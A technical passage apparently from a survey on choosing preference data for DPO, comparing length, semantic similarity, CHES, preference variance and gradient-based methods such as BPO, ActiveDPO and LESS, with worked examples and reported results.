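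The problem should be worse in long responses. Many embedding models average the vectors of all the tokens in a text, so changing a single number in a 200-token response directly affects only 1/200 of the average. The change may also alter the vectors of neighbouring tokens, but the method does not weight it by its importance. Neither Lee and colleagues nor Oprea and Bâra measured how often such cases occur in preference data. Xia and colleagues describe a related failure, in which selection by surface similarity matched a Bengali question with other Bengali text instead of with the same kind of task.

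### Pairs that are too similar for DPO

Even when two responses do mean the same thing, training on them can be worse than wasteful. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) studied DPO training on such pairs. DPO only has to widen the gap between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, so it can lower both as long as the rejected one falls faster. The researchers call a fall in the chosen response's probability "likelihood displacement". The lost probability goes to other responses, which may be better or worse.

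In their simplest experiment, a model had to say in one word whether it agreed with a statement, and DPO trained it on a single prompt to prefer "No" to "Never". With the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01. After five training steps, the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40 on average. The reversal was temporary here, since most of the probability had moved to lower-case "no" by step 25. But a developer who stopped early would have had a model that gave the opposite answer.

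This can happen because of how the model's vectors are arranged. A language model computes a vector for the text so far, called the hidden embedding, and scores each possible next token by the dot product of the hidden embedding with that token's vector. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden embedding along the difference between their two vectors. Suppose the vectors are $(1,0)$ for "No", $(1.2,-0.5)$ for "Never" and $(-1,0)$ for "Yes". The difference is $(-0.2,0.5)$, and adding this to the hidden embedding changes their scores by −0.2, −0.49 and +0.2 respectively. The score for "No" rises relative to "Never", as intended, but the score for "Yes" rises relative to both. Subtracting the vectors mostly cancels the negative meaning that "No" and "Never" share, and the remainder happens to point slightly towards "Yes".

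For longer responses, the DPO gradient given earlier shows when displacement occurs. A small step on one pair changes the log-probability of the chosen response in proportion to

$$\langle g_w,\,g_w-g_l\rangle=\|g_w\|^2-\langle g_w,g_l\rangle$$

so the chosen response becomes less likely when the second term is larger than the first. Razin and colleagues derive a cheaper score with the same structure, using hidden embeddings in place of gradients. Their analysis treats the hidden embeddings as if training could move each one freely, which leads to a weighted sum of dot products. More than 69% of the weights turned out to be positive, and setting them all to one gives the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES):

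$$\mathrm{CHES}_x(y_w,y_l)=\langle H_w,H_l\rangle-\|H_w\|^2,\qquad H_w=\sum_{k=1}^{|y_w|}\mathbf{h}_{x,\,y_{w,<k}}$$

Here $\mathbf{h}_{x,\,y_{w,<k}}$ is the hidden embedding for the prompt and the first $k-1$ tokens of the chosen response, and $H_l$ is the same sum for the rejected one. A high score predicts that the chosen response will become less likely. Computing the score takes only a forward pass through the model. Unlike a cosine, the score changes if the two responses are swapped.

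To test it, the researchers ranked 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs by CHES, took groups of 512 at five points in the ranking, and ran DPO separately on each. In the two larger models tested, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B, the log-probability of the chosen responses always fell more in groups with higher scores. They repeated the test with edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, and with the dot product of the two responses' final hidden embeddings. Neither predicted displacement. The dot product result is only indirect evidence against ordinary semantic similarity, because a model's final hidden embedding is used to predict the next token, while a sentence embedding is meant to represent the whole text.

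CHES also has a length problem. If every hidden embedding were the same vector of length one, the score would be

$$|y_w|\,\big(|y_l|-|y_w|\big)$$

A chosen response of 100 tokens and a rejected one of 200 would score 10,000, and the reverse would score −20,000, with no difference in content. Real hidden embeddings are not identical, but for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback over 99% of their dot products were positive, which has a similar effect. The highest-scoring pairs tended to have longer rejected responses. Razin and colleagues did not test length difference as a rival predictor, so some of the success of CHES in this experiment may come from length. For filtering data they use a corrected version, which replaces each sum with an average:

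$$\overline{\mathrm{CHES}}_x(y_w,y_l)=\left\langle\frac{H_w}{|y_w|},\frac{H_l}{|y_l|}\right\rangle-\left\|\frac{H_w}{|y_w|}\right\|^2$$

With identical hidden embeddings, this version is zero whatever the lengths.

The goal of the filtering experiment was to make two models refuse more of the unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt, and a refusal always beat a non-refusal. Since the models were already fairly cautious, both responses were refusals for over 70% of the prompts, and in those cases a small reward model picked the winner. DPO on the resulting pairs instead lowered the refusal rate from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

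The researchers then kept only the 5% of pairs (about 18) with the lowest length-corrected CHES scores. DPO on this small set raised the refusal rates of both models, and raised them more than training on all the pairs with an added term that rewards imitating the chosen response. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but refusal rates fell again with larger shares.

Filtering reduced the displacement but did not stop it. The average log-probability of the chosen responses still fell by 45.7 for Gemma and 27.7 for Llama, compared with 59.2 and 48.1 without filtering. The main improvement was therefore in which responses gained the probability that the chosen ones lost. The low-scoring pairs also tended to have one refusal and one non-refusal, so a developer might get much of the benefit by discarding pairs with two refusals or two non-refusals. The experiment did not compare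 CHES with that rule or with a random 5% of pairs. Razin and colleagues leave open whether filtering by CHES helps with ordinary instructions.

This supports dropping prompts whose responses are all alike, but for a different reason from the one behind the second use of similarity. Two refusals of an unsafe request may well show that the model has already learned to refuse it, and training the model to prefer one of them can make it less likely to refuse.

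### Disagreement in preference

Another way to find such prompts is to ask whether a judge would care which response it got, regardless of how the responses are worded. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, sample five responses to each prompt from the model they plan to train and score them with a reward model $r_\phi$. The scores give a preference probability for every pair, and the preference variance is the average squared distance of these probabilities from one half:

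$$\widehat{\mathrm{PVar}}[x]=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\left(\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_i)-r_\phi(x,y_j)\big)-\tfrac12\right)^2$$

The variance of the preference probability ranges from 0 to 0.25. If there are only two responses and their rewards differ by 0.2, the preference probability is 0.55 and the variance is 0.002. If the rewards differ by 3, the probability is 0.95 and the variance is 0.20. Two correct answers about rice that are worded differently should therefore have a low variance, while "two hours" and "twelve hours" should have a high one, provided the reward model gives the wrong answer a much lower reward.

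Guo and colleagues justify the measure with an upper bound on the DPO gradient for a prompt:

$$\|\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(x)\|\le 8\,\beta\,|y|\,\gamma\,\mathrm{PVar}_\theta[x]^{1/3}$$

where $|y|$ is the maximum response length, $\gamma$ limits how fast the model's outputs can change with its parameters, and $\mathrm{PVar}_\theta$ uses the model's own implicit rewards. The cube root makes this a loose limit, since cutting the variance by a factor of 125 lowers the bound only by a factor of five.

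A more serious problem is that the proof averages over pairs of independent samples, with no label deciding which response is the winner. At the first step of DPO all implicit rewards are zero, so $\mathrm{PVar}_\theta$ is zero and the bound implies a zero gradient. But for a labelled pair, the gradient at that step is $-\tfrac{\beta}{2}(g_w-g_l)$, which is generally not zero. The intuition still partly holds, because a judge that is nearly indifferent between responses gives nearly random labels, whose effects tend to cancel over many pairs. The theorem does not prove this, so the case for preference variance depends on the experiments.

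In the main experiment, the researchers trained on the half of the prompts with the highest variance, the half with the lowest, or a random half. Each pair consisted of the responses that the reward model scored highest and lowest. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Model and prompts | Highest variance | Random | Lowest variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, UltraFeedback | 36.2% | 34.9% | 34.8% |
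| Llama-3.1-8B, Chatbot Arena | 36.2% | 33.6% | 32.9% |
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 31.2% | 31.0% | 30.1% |
| Mistral-7B, Chatbot Arena | 32.5% | 29.1% | 28.2% |

The standard errors are one to two points, so most of these differences could each be due to chance. But the highest-variance half came first in every row, so a small real benefit is likely. It also scored 0.4 to 2.1 points higher than prompts selected by the largest difference in reward between any two responses, across two other datasets and three sizes of reward model.

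Another experiment used UltraFeedback's original pairs. The paper calls their labels human, but they come from GPT-4. Training on the 10% of prompts with the highest variance gave a length-controlled win rate of 34.3%, compared with 32.5% for the full dataset. There was no random 10% for comparison, so it's hard to tell how much of the gain came from the choice of prompts and how much from training on fewer of them.

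Guo and colleagues found high preference variance helpful, while Lee and colleagues found the High Variance region of their Alignment Data Map the least useful. The two measures are very different. The Alignment Data Map measures how much responses from four different models vary in their similarity to a GPT-4o answer, and a large spread can mean that some responses are poor or off topic. Preference variance compares responses from the one model being trained, and a large value means that the reward model scores some of its answers much higher than others.

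Preference variance still depends on what the reward model scores highly. If the reward model gives more weight to detail than to correctness, as several did on RM-Bench, a prompt can have high variance because its responses differ in length or formatting, even if they give the same advice.

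## BPO: length, similarity and gradients compared directly

The experiments so far tested length and similarity separately, on different data and for different purposes. In November 2024, Wang and colleagues compared both with gradients in a single experiment, as ways of deciding what to include in a DPO training set. Gradients produced the best model on both datasets and both benchmarks. However, the experiment used the three measures in different roles, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference in scores comes from the measures themselves.

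### Breadth, depth and the BPO pipeline

Balanced preference optimization (BPO) balances two properties of a dataset, knowledge breadth and knowledge depth. Knowledge breadth is the range of material the data covers, which depends on the number and variety of prompts. Knowledge depth depends on how many response pairs each prompt receives. A dataset of 12,000 prompts with one pair each is the same size as one of 1,000 prompts with 12 pairs each, but it has more breadth and less depth.

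Wang and colleagues first reduce the breadth of the prompts by clustering them and keeping 10%, which leaves 2,744 prompts from HH-RLHF. They then generate 16 responses to each prompt, deliberately eliciting some unsafe ones, and score every response with GPT-4. The 16 responses to each prompt make 120 pairs, and the researchers keep the 10% of pairs with the largest score gaps, an average of 12 per prompt and 32,928 in total.

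If 2,744 is a tenth of the original prompts, there were about 27,000 of them, so the new pool has roughly as many pairs as a dataset with one pair per original prompt, but spread over far fewer prompts. Simple Balance is the researchers' name for training on this pool with no further selection. They report that even this uniform approach improves the model significantly.

The extra depth adds less variety than 16 responses might suggest, because the largest score gaps all involve the best and worst responses. Suppose GPT-4's scores for one prompt are evenly spaced from 1 to 16. The 12 pairs used are then one with a gap of 15, two with 14, three with 13, four with 12 and two with 11. Each combines one of the five best responses with one of the five worst, and the six in the middle are never used. Training therefore repeats contrasts between good and bad answers and includes few or no comparisons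 between two decent ones.

BPO then uses gradients to choose pairs from this pool. The researchers compute a gradient for each pair, compress it to 8,192 numbers, and group the results into 50 clusters. They keep the pairs nearest the centre of each cluster and train the model on them with DPO. They tried keeping 1%, 5% and 10% of the pairs. At 10%, about 3,300 of the HH-RLHF pairs would remain, or an average of 66 per cluster. In this version, a prompt's depth is the number of its pairs that lie close enough to a centre to be kept, rather than a number set by a formula.

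Wang and colleagues (NAACL, April 2025) justify the gradient step by arguing that some samples are more useful to a model than others, so samples need different depths. In their view, a gradient can estimate this usefulness because it reflects the direction in which training on the sample would move the model. Response length and semantic similarity have no such connection to the model being trained.

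### The two rival formulas

The alternatives to gradients set the depth of each prompt directly. Each divides a total budget $N$ among the prompts. The length rule is

$$d_i=\left\lceil N\,\frac{v_i}{\sum_j v_j}\right\rceil$$

where $d_i$ is the depth of prompt $i$, $v_i$ is the variance of the lengths of its responses, and the brackets mean rounding up. The similarity rule is

$$d_i=\left\lceil N\,\frac{1/\bar s_i}{\sum_j 1/\bar s_j}\right\rceil$$

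where $\bar s_i$ is the average semantic similarity over all pairs of responses to prompt $i$. A prompt gets more depth under the first rule if its responses vary in length, and under the second if they differ in meaning.

The length rule therefore does not favour long responses. A prompt with four 500-token responses and a prompt with four 50-token responses both have zero variance in length, so both get the minimum depth. The rule presumably uses variance because responses of different lengths may cover different amounts of material. Its results cannot confirm or refute the claim that longer responses teach more, which Zhao and colleagues tested by training on the 1,000 longest.

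The table applies both rules to three prompts with $N=12$. The last column uses a variant of the similarity rule that makes depth proportional to $1-\bar s_i$, which Wang and colleagues did not test.

| Response lengths | Variance | Depth by length | Mean similarity | Depth by similarity | Depth by $1-\bar s_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 110, 90, 100 | 50 | 1 | 0.70 | 5 | 8 |
| 50, 400, 150, 200 | 16,250 | 12 | 0.95 | 4 | 2 |
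| 180, 220, 200, 200 | 200 | 1 | 0.85 | 4 | 4 |

(Four responses make only six pairs, so a depth of 12 assumes a larger pool, such as BPO's 16 responses per prompt.)

The length rule assigns nearly all the depth to the second prompt, whose responses say much the same thing at different lengths. The first prompt has the most varied answers but gets a depth of 1 because they are equally long. Squaring makes the imbalance worse, since a response twice as far from the average length counts four times as much, but it is not the main cause. If the rule used the standard deviation instead of the variance, the depths would still be 1, 11 and 2.

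The similarity rule has the opposite weakness, because it hardly distinguishes between the prompts. Responses to the same question usually share a topic, so their similarities tend to fall in a narrow, high range, and the inverses are close together too. For example, the inverse of 0.70 is only 1.36 times the inverse of 0.95. With a larger budget averaging 12 per prompt, the three depths would be 15, 11 and 12.

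This problem comes more from the formula than from similarity itself. With the same numbers, $1-\bar s_i$ gives the most varied prompt four times the depth of the least varied one. Training a model with the inverse rule therefore mostly tests the effect of giving every prompt about the same depth, and a poor result would not show that the embeddings had missed the differences between responses.

### The results and the random control

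Wang and colleagues ran the comparison on HH-RLHF and on SafeRLHF, a dataset of preferences about how helpful and harmless answers are. The table also includes a control from their main results, a model trained on a random 10% of the data. The AlpacaEval figures are raw win rates against text-davinci-003.

| Method | SafeRLHF, MT-Bench | SafeRLHF, AlpacaEval | HH-RLHF, MT-Bench | HH-RLHF, AlpacaEval |
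|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length variance | 4.48 | 34.85% | 4.27 | 24.61% |
| Inverse similarity | 4.92 | 40.87% | 4.68 | 29.75% |
| Random 10% | 5.02 | 43.48% | 4.21 | 23.75% |
| Gradient clusters | 5.45 | 48.24% | 5.48 | 40.25% |

On AlpacaEval, gradients scored higher than similarity by 7.4 points with SafeRLHF data and by 10.5 with HH-RLHF data. With 805 instructions, the sampling error of a difference between two win rates is at most about 2.5 points, so the choice of test instructions is unlikely to explain either lead.

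On SafeRLHF, both length and similarity scored below random selection on both benchmarks. The similarity model's AlpacaEval deficit of 2.6 points could be chance, but the length model's deficit of 8.6 points probably is not. Without the random control, similarity would appear to be a moderately good measure that gradients improve on. On HH-RLHF, similarity scored six points better than random selection, while allocating depth by length variance made little difference.

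Length variance's poor result on SafeRLHF is somewhat surprising. For an unsafe request, high variance may mean that some responses are short refusals and others are long attempts to comply, and such pairs seemed to be the useful ones in the refusal experiments of Razin and colleagues. One possible explanation is that the model loses breadth because the rule concentrates so much of the budget on a few prompts. In the worked example, one prompt took 12 of the 14 places. Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation. Testing a length rule with a cap on the depth of each prompt would show whether the concentration caused the poor result.

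Random selection is a strong baseline in recent experiments too. *Random Is Hard to Beat* compared it with a method that picks prompts on which the model is uncertain, then picks the pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward. With the same number of labels, the method had no consistent advantage in win rate, although each round of selection and training took about 20 times as long. The experiment did not test gradient clustering, so it is not evidence against BPO. But it shows why a method that beats another selection method may still not be worth using, since random selection may do as well in less time.

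### What else differed between the models

The length and similarity formulas set how many pairs each prompt receives, whereas the gradient method selects individual pairs. Because the measure and the type of selection changed together, the experiment cannot show which of them produced the improvement. Selecting individual pairs may work better than setting quotas for prompts. If so, clustering ordinary text embeddings of the pairs and keeping those nearest each centre might have produced much of the same gain.

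The amount of training data may also have differed. Wang and colleagues do not state how many pairs they used for the length and similarity models, or whether the number matched the gradient model's. The formulas do not guarantee equal totals, because rounding up gives every prompt at least one place. In the example above, a budget of 12 became 14 under the length rule and 13 under the similarity rule. With 2,744 prompts, rounding adds at most 2,744 places, which is about 8% of a budget of 32,928 but about 83% of a budget of 3,293.

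The source of the responses matters even more. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues changed how they generated the responses, and the AlpacaEval win rate moved from 31.18% to 46.18%. This 15-point range is larger than either of gradients' leads over similarity. The researchers do not say which responses the length and similarity models were trained on. If these differed from the gradient model's, that could account for the whole result.

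The gradient method's lead also depends on its settings. With 100 clusters instead of 50, its AlpacaEval win rate on HH-RLHF fell from 40.25% to 34.16%, which cut its lead over similarity from 10.5 points to 4.4. There is no obvious reason why 50 would suit another dataset, so a developer would probably need to tune the number. The proxies had no equivalent setting, although similarity might have done better with a different formula.

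Finally, Wang and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars. The sampling error above reflects only the choice of test instructions, not variation between training runs, which can be large. In one harmlessness experiment in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, DPO on randomly selected pairs lowered Gemma-2B's score on general benchmarks by an average of 9.55 points, with a standard deviation of 15.90 between runs. Some runs collapsed and others did not. This is an extreme case, measured on general ability with a small model, and AlpacaEval win rates may vary less. Even so, two or three runs per method would make the comparison much more convincing.

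### Raw win rates and unchecked facts

Raw win rates add another uncertainty because judges tend to favour longer answers. In the test by Dubois and colleagues described earlier, asking for detailed instead of concise answers raised Mixtral-8x7B's raw win rate from 13.7% to 24.6%, but its length-controlled rate only from 23.0% to 23.2%. Length alone can therefore produce a gap of about 11 points, roughly the size of the gradient model's lead on HH-RLHF. The comparison is only approximate because the two experiments used different opponents.

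Whether this happened in BPO depends on how long each model's answers were. Gradient selection can be sensitive to length. In a test on reward models, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) found in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* that the preferred response was the shorter one in 80.6% of the pairs selected by TracIn, a gradient-based method, compared with 39.9% under random selection. Training on such pairs would teach a model to write less, which would lower its raw win rate. But TracIn scores examples against a target set, while BPO looks for typical pairs, so there is no reason to assume that BPO also favors pairs where the shorter response is preferred.

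In one later experiment, Wang and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback with BPO and reported a length-controlled win rate of 44.75%. This makes it less likely that BPO's good results come only from longer answers. However, they did not train length or similarity models on UltraFeedback, so the three-way comparison still relies on raw win rates and MT-Bench scores.

The word "knowledge" in the names of breadth and depth also overstates what the experiment measured, because no step in the pipeline checks facts. GPT-4 scores the responses, and the gradient step uses the pairs those scores produce. If GPT-4 scores a detailed answer with an invented fact above a short correct one, DPO trains the model to prefer the detailed answer. A GPT-4 judge in the final evaluation may then reward the same mistake. Wang and colleagues list their reliance on GPT-4 scoring as a limitation. One could test whether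 deeper training taught the models more by counting the supported facts in their answers, as Wei and colleagues do, or by using questions with an answer key.

### Typical pairs and unusual pairs

A pair near the centre of a cluster has a gradient typical of the pairs around it. Wang and colleagues treat this as a sign that the pair is informative, but pairs far from the centre can be informative too. For example, a cluster might contain five pairs with gradient features $(1,0)$, $(1,0.1)$, $(1,-0.1)$, $(0.9,0)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$. The centre is $(0.9,0.16)$, and the second pair is the closest to it, at a distance of 0.12. The fifth is the furthest away, at 0.71, so BPO would discard it first, even though it is the only one that would move the model much in the second direction. The other four would have nearly the same effect, so after training on one of them the model may have little to gain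 from the rest.

There is still a good reason to discard unusual pairs, because some of them have the wrong label. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses changes the sign of $g_w-g_l$, so at the first step of DPO a mislabelled pair has exactly the opposite gradient to the correctly labelled version. If most similar pairs have correct labels, the mislabelled one will lie far from them, and keeping typical pairs could remove this noise. It would not remove a mistake that most of the labels share. If GPT-4 consistently gives higher scores to padded answers, pairs that teach padding will be typical, and some of them will be near a centre.

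Later work on preference data used a similar gradient feature with nearly the opposite rule. Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *ActiveDPO*, choose pairs whose gradients differ from those of the pairs already selected. For two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ to a prompt $x$, they take the difference between the gradients of their implicit rewards,

$$\phi=\nabla r_\theta(x,y_1)-\nabla r_\theta(x,y_2)$$

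and compress it to 8,192 numbers. The score of the pair is

$$u=\sqrt{\phi^\top V^{-1}\phi}$$

where the matrix $V$ adds up $\phi\phi^\top$ over all the pairs chosen so far. A direction that many chosen pairs share gets a large entry in $V$, which lowers the score of any further pair in that direction.

The cluster above shows how ActiveDPO differs from BPO. Let $V$ start as the identity matrix, which is invertible, and suppose ActiveDPO has already chosen one pair with $\phi=(1,0)$. Then $V$ has 2 and 1 on its diagonal. Another pair with $\phi=(1,0)$ would score $\sqrt{1/2}=0.71$, while the unusual pair scores $\sqrt{0.36/2+0.64}=0.91$. ActiveDPO therefore selects the pair that BPO discards first. Swapping the two responses changes the sign of $\phi$ but not the score, so a developer can choose pairs this way before anyone has labelled them.

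Lin and colleagues tested the method with Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen3-4B on Reddit summaries and WebGPT questions. In each round, the model generated three responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which made 3,000 pairs, and the method picked 50 of them for labelling. Models trained on those pairs received higher average rewards than models trained on random pairs or on pairs from two earlier selection methods, though some differences were small by the last round.

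These results share a weakness with BPO's, because the same reward model labelled the selected pairs and scored the final answers. This is a particular concern on WebGPT, since Singhal and colleagues found that the scores of a reward model trained on that dataset closely followed length. Lin and colleagues rescaled every gradient to the same size to keep length from influencing the selection, and this improved the results on WebGPT. But rescaling does not remove any preference for length that the reward model may have.

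Another of their experiments supports the basic argument for gradients. They fine-tuned Gemma-2B on two datasets to get two starting models, then trained both with DPO on each of three sets of preference pairs. One set produced the best win rate for one model and the worst for the other, which fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that a pair's value depends on the model. A gradient measure can rate the same pair differently for different models, although they did not test here whether those ratings are right.

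ActiveDPO and BPO are not directly comparable. ActiveDPO chooses pairs before they are labelled, so label noise cannot influence its choices, and because each label costs money, choosing redundant pairs wastes money. BPO chooses among pairs that GPT-4 has already scored, so losing some variety may be worth it to remove mistakes. BPO also keeps pairs from many clusters, so its final set is varied even though the pairs within each cluster are alike. Both methods beat random selection, which suggests that gradients contain useful information, but not that typical pairs are the best to keep.

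### Gradients and embeddings with the same formula

A fairer comparison of gradients with semantic similarity would use the same formula for both and change only the vectors. *Prismatic Synthesis* (Jung, Han and colleagues, 2025) did this for supervised fine-tuning data. It tested which measure of a dataset's diversity best predicts how well a model trained on that dataset will do on unfamiliar tests.

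They used the Vendi score, which is roughly the number of distinct directions in a set of vectors. They scale each vector to length one, compute the dot product of every pair, and divide by the number of examples. If the resulting matrix has eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, which add up to 1, the score is

$$\exp\left(-\sum_i\lambda_i\log\lambda_i\right)$$

The score is 1 if all the vectors are identical, and 2 if half point one way and half point at a right angle to them. A 90 to 10 split between those directions gives 1.38, because the second direction is rare. Jung and colleagues call the version that uses gradients G-Vendi.

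They generated pools of 1.5 million examples each for mathematics and for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one statement follows from another. From these pools they drew 300 training sets with different levels of diversity, trained a model on each, and tested it on seven benchmarks unlike the training data. All the examples for a task came from the same process, and the researchers compared sets of the same size, so differences in quality or quantity should not explain the results. The table gives the rank correlation between each diversity measure and the models' performance.

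| Diversity measure | Mathematics | Language inference |
|---|---|---|
| Vendi score of gradients (G-Vendi) | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Vendi score of text embeddings | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Average dissimilarity of text embeddings | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Variety of two-word sequences | 0.74 | 0.66 |

Gradients predicted performance better than embeddings on both tasks, though the difference on language inference was small. The gradients came from a model with half a billion parameters and the embeddings from one 14 times as large, so the advantage did not depend on a stronger model. Embeddings were still useful predictors, which is a further reason to think that BPO's similarity formula understated their value.

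A second experiment shows what embeddings missed. Jung and colleagues built two sets of mathematics problems, using example problems and personas, which are short descriptions of imaginary people, as inspiration for the generating model. The first set came from 10,000 example problems and 100 personas, and the second from 100 example problems and 10,000 personas. The first therefore varies mainly in reasoning and the second mainly in setting. Each training set has 10,000 problems, and the table gives performance as a percentage of that of a model trained on the whole pool.

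| | Varied reasoning | Varied settings |
|---|---|---|
| Performance on unfamiliar tests | 54.8% | 38.2% |
| Vendi score of gradients | 63.2 | 51.9 |
| Vendi score of text embeddings | 22.0 | 24.5 |

Ranking the two sets by their embeddings gave the wrong order. A problem about a baker and one about an astronaut get different embeddings even if both need the same calculation, but their gradients are evidently more alike. This fits the earlier concern that embeddings mainly reflect topic and wording.

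The study supports Wang and colleagues' choice of gradients over similarity, but not their preference for pairs near a centre. Jung and colleagues built a dataset by clustering examples by their gradients and adding new ones only to clusters that had few. Performance kept improving as the dataset grew to a million examples, while adding data without this rule brought little benefit beyond about 100,000. These results may not apply to preference pairs, where the gradient depends on the difference between two responses and an unusual example is more likely to be a labelling error.

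### Gradient methods that lost to random selection

There is also evidence from preference data against gradients. In Kim and colleagues' tests of BALIGN, every method selected 5% of the pairs. The table gives the gain in preference accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF.

| Selection method | Uses gradients | Gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| LESS | Yes | 3.94 |
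| NICE | Yes | 4.33 |
| OGS | Yes | 6.17 |
| GrADS | Yes | 6.52 |
| Random | No | 7.00 |
| BALIGN | No | 10.82 |

All four gradient methods did worse than random selection. BALIGN did best and needs at most one forward pass per example, while Kim and colleagues describe the compute required by most of the gradient methods as prohibitive. On this test, low-compute measures that included length and a crude form of similarity clearly beat gradients, the reverse of the result in BPO.

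The BALIGN and BPO results contradict each other less than they seem to, because the two papers use length and similarity differently. BALIGN avoids pairs with a large difference in length, whereas BPO's length rule favours prompts whose responses vary in length, so both results are consistent with large differences in length being bad for training. For similarity, BALIGN compares each example with tests of general ability, while BPO compares responses to the same prompt with each other.

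The gradient methods were also at a disadvantage. All four were designed for supervised fine-tuning, and methods such as LESS select examples that should lower the loss on a validation set. Kim and colleagues took the validation examples from tests of general ability in subjects such as mathematics and coding. LESS therefore selected preference pairs that should help with those subjects, so it is not surprising that the pairs taught the model little about harmlessness. BPO, which uses no validation set, was not among the methods tested. A gradient method's performance depends on how it uses the gradients and, for methods like LESS, on which examples it is set to match.

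## LESS: why gradient selection favoured short examples

BPO took its compressed gradients from LESS, a method that Xia and colleagues designed for supervised fine-tuning. Given a handful of examples of one task, LESS aims to find the training data in a large, mixed pool that will help most with that task. When Xia and colleagues applied the standard influence formula directly, it selected mostly very short responses, and on two of three benchmarks the resulting models did slightly worse than models trained on random data. Rescaling the gradients fixed most of this. BPO's published description doesn't include this step, so length may have affected its selection too.

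### From one training step to a score

Suppose training moves a model's parameters from $\theta$ to $\theta+\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is small. If we ignore curvature, the loss on a validation example $z'$ becomes

$$L(z';\theta+\Delta)\approx L(z';\theta)+\langle\nabla_\theta L(z';\theta),\Delta\rangle$$

One step of plain gradient descent on a training example $z$ with learning rate $\eta$ changes the parameters by $\Delta=-\eta\nabla_\theta L(z;\theta)$. Substituting this gives the earlier estimate that the loss on $z'$ falls by about $\eta$ times the dot product of the two gradients.

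Suppose a model has two parameters, a learning rate of 0.01 and a validation gradient of $(2,1)$. A training example with gradient $(1,1)$ has a dot product of 3 with the validation gradient, so one gradient step on that example lowers the validation loss by about 0.03. An example with gradient $(1,-2)$ has a dot product of zero and leaves the loss almost unchanged, and one with gradient $(-1,0)$ has a dot product of $-2$ and raises the loss by about 0.02.

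Training usually goes through the data several times, so the influence of an example over a whole run is a sum over $N$ epochs:

$$\mathrm{Inf}(z,z')=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bar\eta_i\,\langle\nabla_\theta L(z';\theta_i),\nabla_\theta L(z;\theta_i)\rangle$$

Here $\bar\eta_i$ is the average learning rate in epoch $i$ and $\theta_i$ is the model at the end of it. The later models depend on the training data, which the developer has not chosen yet. So Xia and colleagues first do a short warm-up run on a random 5% of the pool for four epochs, save the model after each one, and compute every gradient from those four saved models.

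The estimate also scores each training example separately, so two copies of a high-scoring example get the same score, although the second copy probably adds little.

### Adam, low-rank adapters and random projection

Developers rarely use plain gradient descent to train language models. The usual optimiser, Adam, keeps two running averages for every parameter, $m$ for its gradients and $v$ for its squared gradients. Its step is $-\eta\,\Gamma$, with

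$$\Gamma(z,\theta)=\frac{m}{\sqrt{v+\epsilon}}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Dividing by the typical size of a parameter's gradients makes the steps more even across parameters, and this can change which examples appear helpful. Suppose a training example has gradient $(3,\,0.1)$ and these are also the typical sizes for the two parameters. If we leave out the effect of earlier gradients on $m$, Adam's step is in proportion to $(1,1)$. With a validation gradient of $(1,-2)$, the plain dot product is 2.8, so the example seems to help. With Adam's step it is −1, so training on the example would do harm.

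LESS therefore uses $\Gamma$ for the training example and the ordinary gradient for the validation example. The warm-up run supplies the running averages. In a test where the warm-up used the whole pool, the Adam version averaged 50.5 across three benchmarks and the plain version 49.7. The warm-up mattered more. When Xia and colleagues skipped it and used gradients from the original model, the average was 46.2, almost the same as the 46.0 from random selection.

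A model with seven billion parameters has a gradient of seven billion numbers for every example, too many to store. LESS shrinks the gradient in two stages. The first is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's original weights and trains small matrices added alongside them. For Llama-2-7B, this leaves 135 million trainable parameters, less than 2% of the model.

The second is random projection, which multiplies the gradient by a matrix of random +1s and −1s. Each number in the compressed vector is the sum of the gradient's entries with random signs. On average, the product of two gradients' sums equals their dot product. Take the gradients $(2,1)$ and $(1,1)$, whose dot product is 3. If the signs are the same for both entries, the sums are 3 and 2 (or −3 and −2), and their product is 6. If the signs differ, the product is 0. Both cases are equally likely, so the average is 3.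 LESS averages over 8,192 sets of signs, which reduces the typical error in a cosine to roughly 0.01.

For a pool of 270,000 examples and four saved models, the compressed gradients take up 17.7 gigabytes, while the LoRA gradients without projection would need about 290 terabytes. Computing the gradients took 48 hours on one A100 processor, and scoring the pool for a new task took less than a minute. The gradients of the training examples can be reused, so they only have to be computed once per pool.

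### The Bengali question

Xia and colleagues tested LESS on MMLU, TyDiQA (questions about passages in nine languages) and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of reasoning tasks. For each subtask, such as one language in TyDiQA, they averaged the gradients of its few validation examples. LESS scored each training example by the highest similarity between its gradient and any subtask's average, and kept the top 5%.

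LESS compares gradient selection with two methods based on text similarity. One uses BM25, a word-matching score from search engines, and the other compares hidden representations (the hidden embeddings described earlier). The table gives Llama-2-7B's scores after training.

| Training data | MMLU | TyDiQA | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 5% | 46.5 | 52.7 | 38.9 |
| BM25, 5% | 47.6 | 52.7 | 39.8 |
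| Hidden representations, 5% | 45.0 | 46.8 | 36.7 |
| LESS, 5% | 50.2 | 56.2 | 41.5 |
| Full dataset | 51.6 | 54.0 | 43.2 |

LESS beat the other selection methods on every benchmark, though with this model it beat training on the full dataset only on TyDiQA. Selecting by hidden representations was worse than selecting at random.

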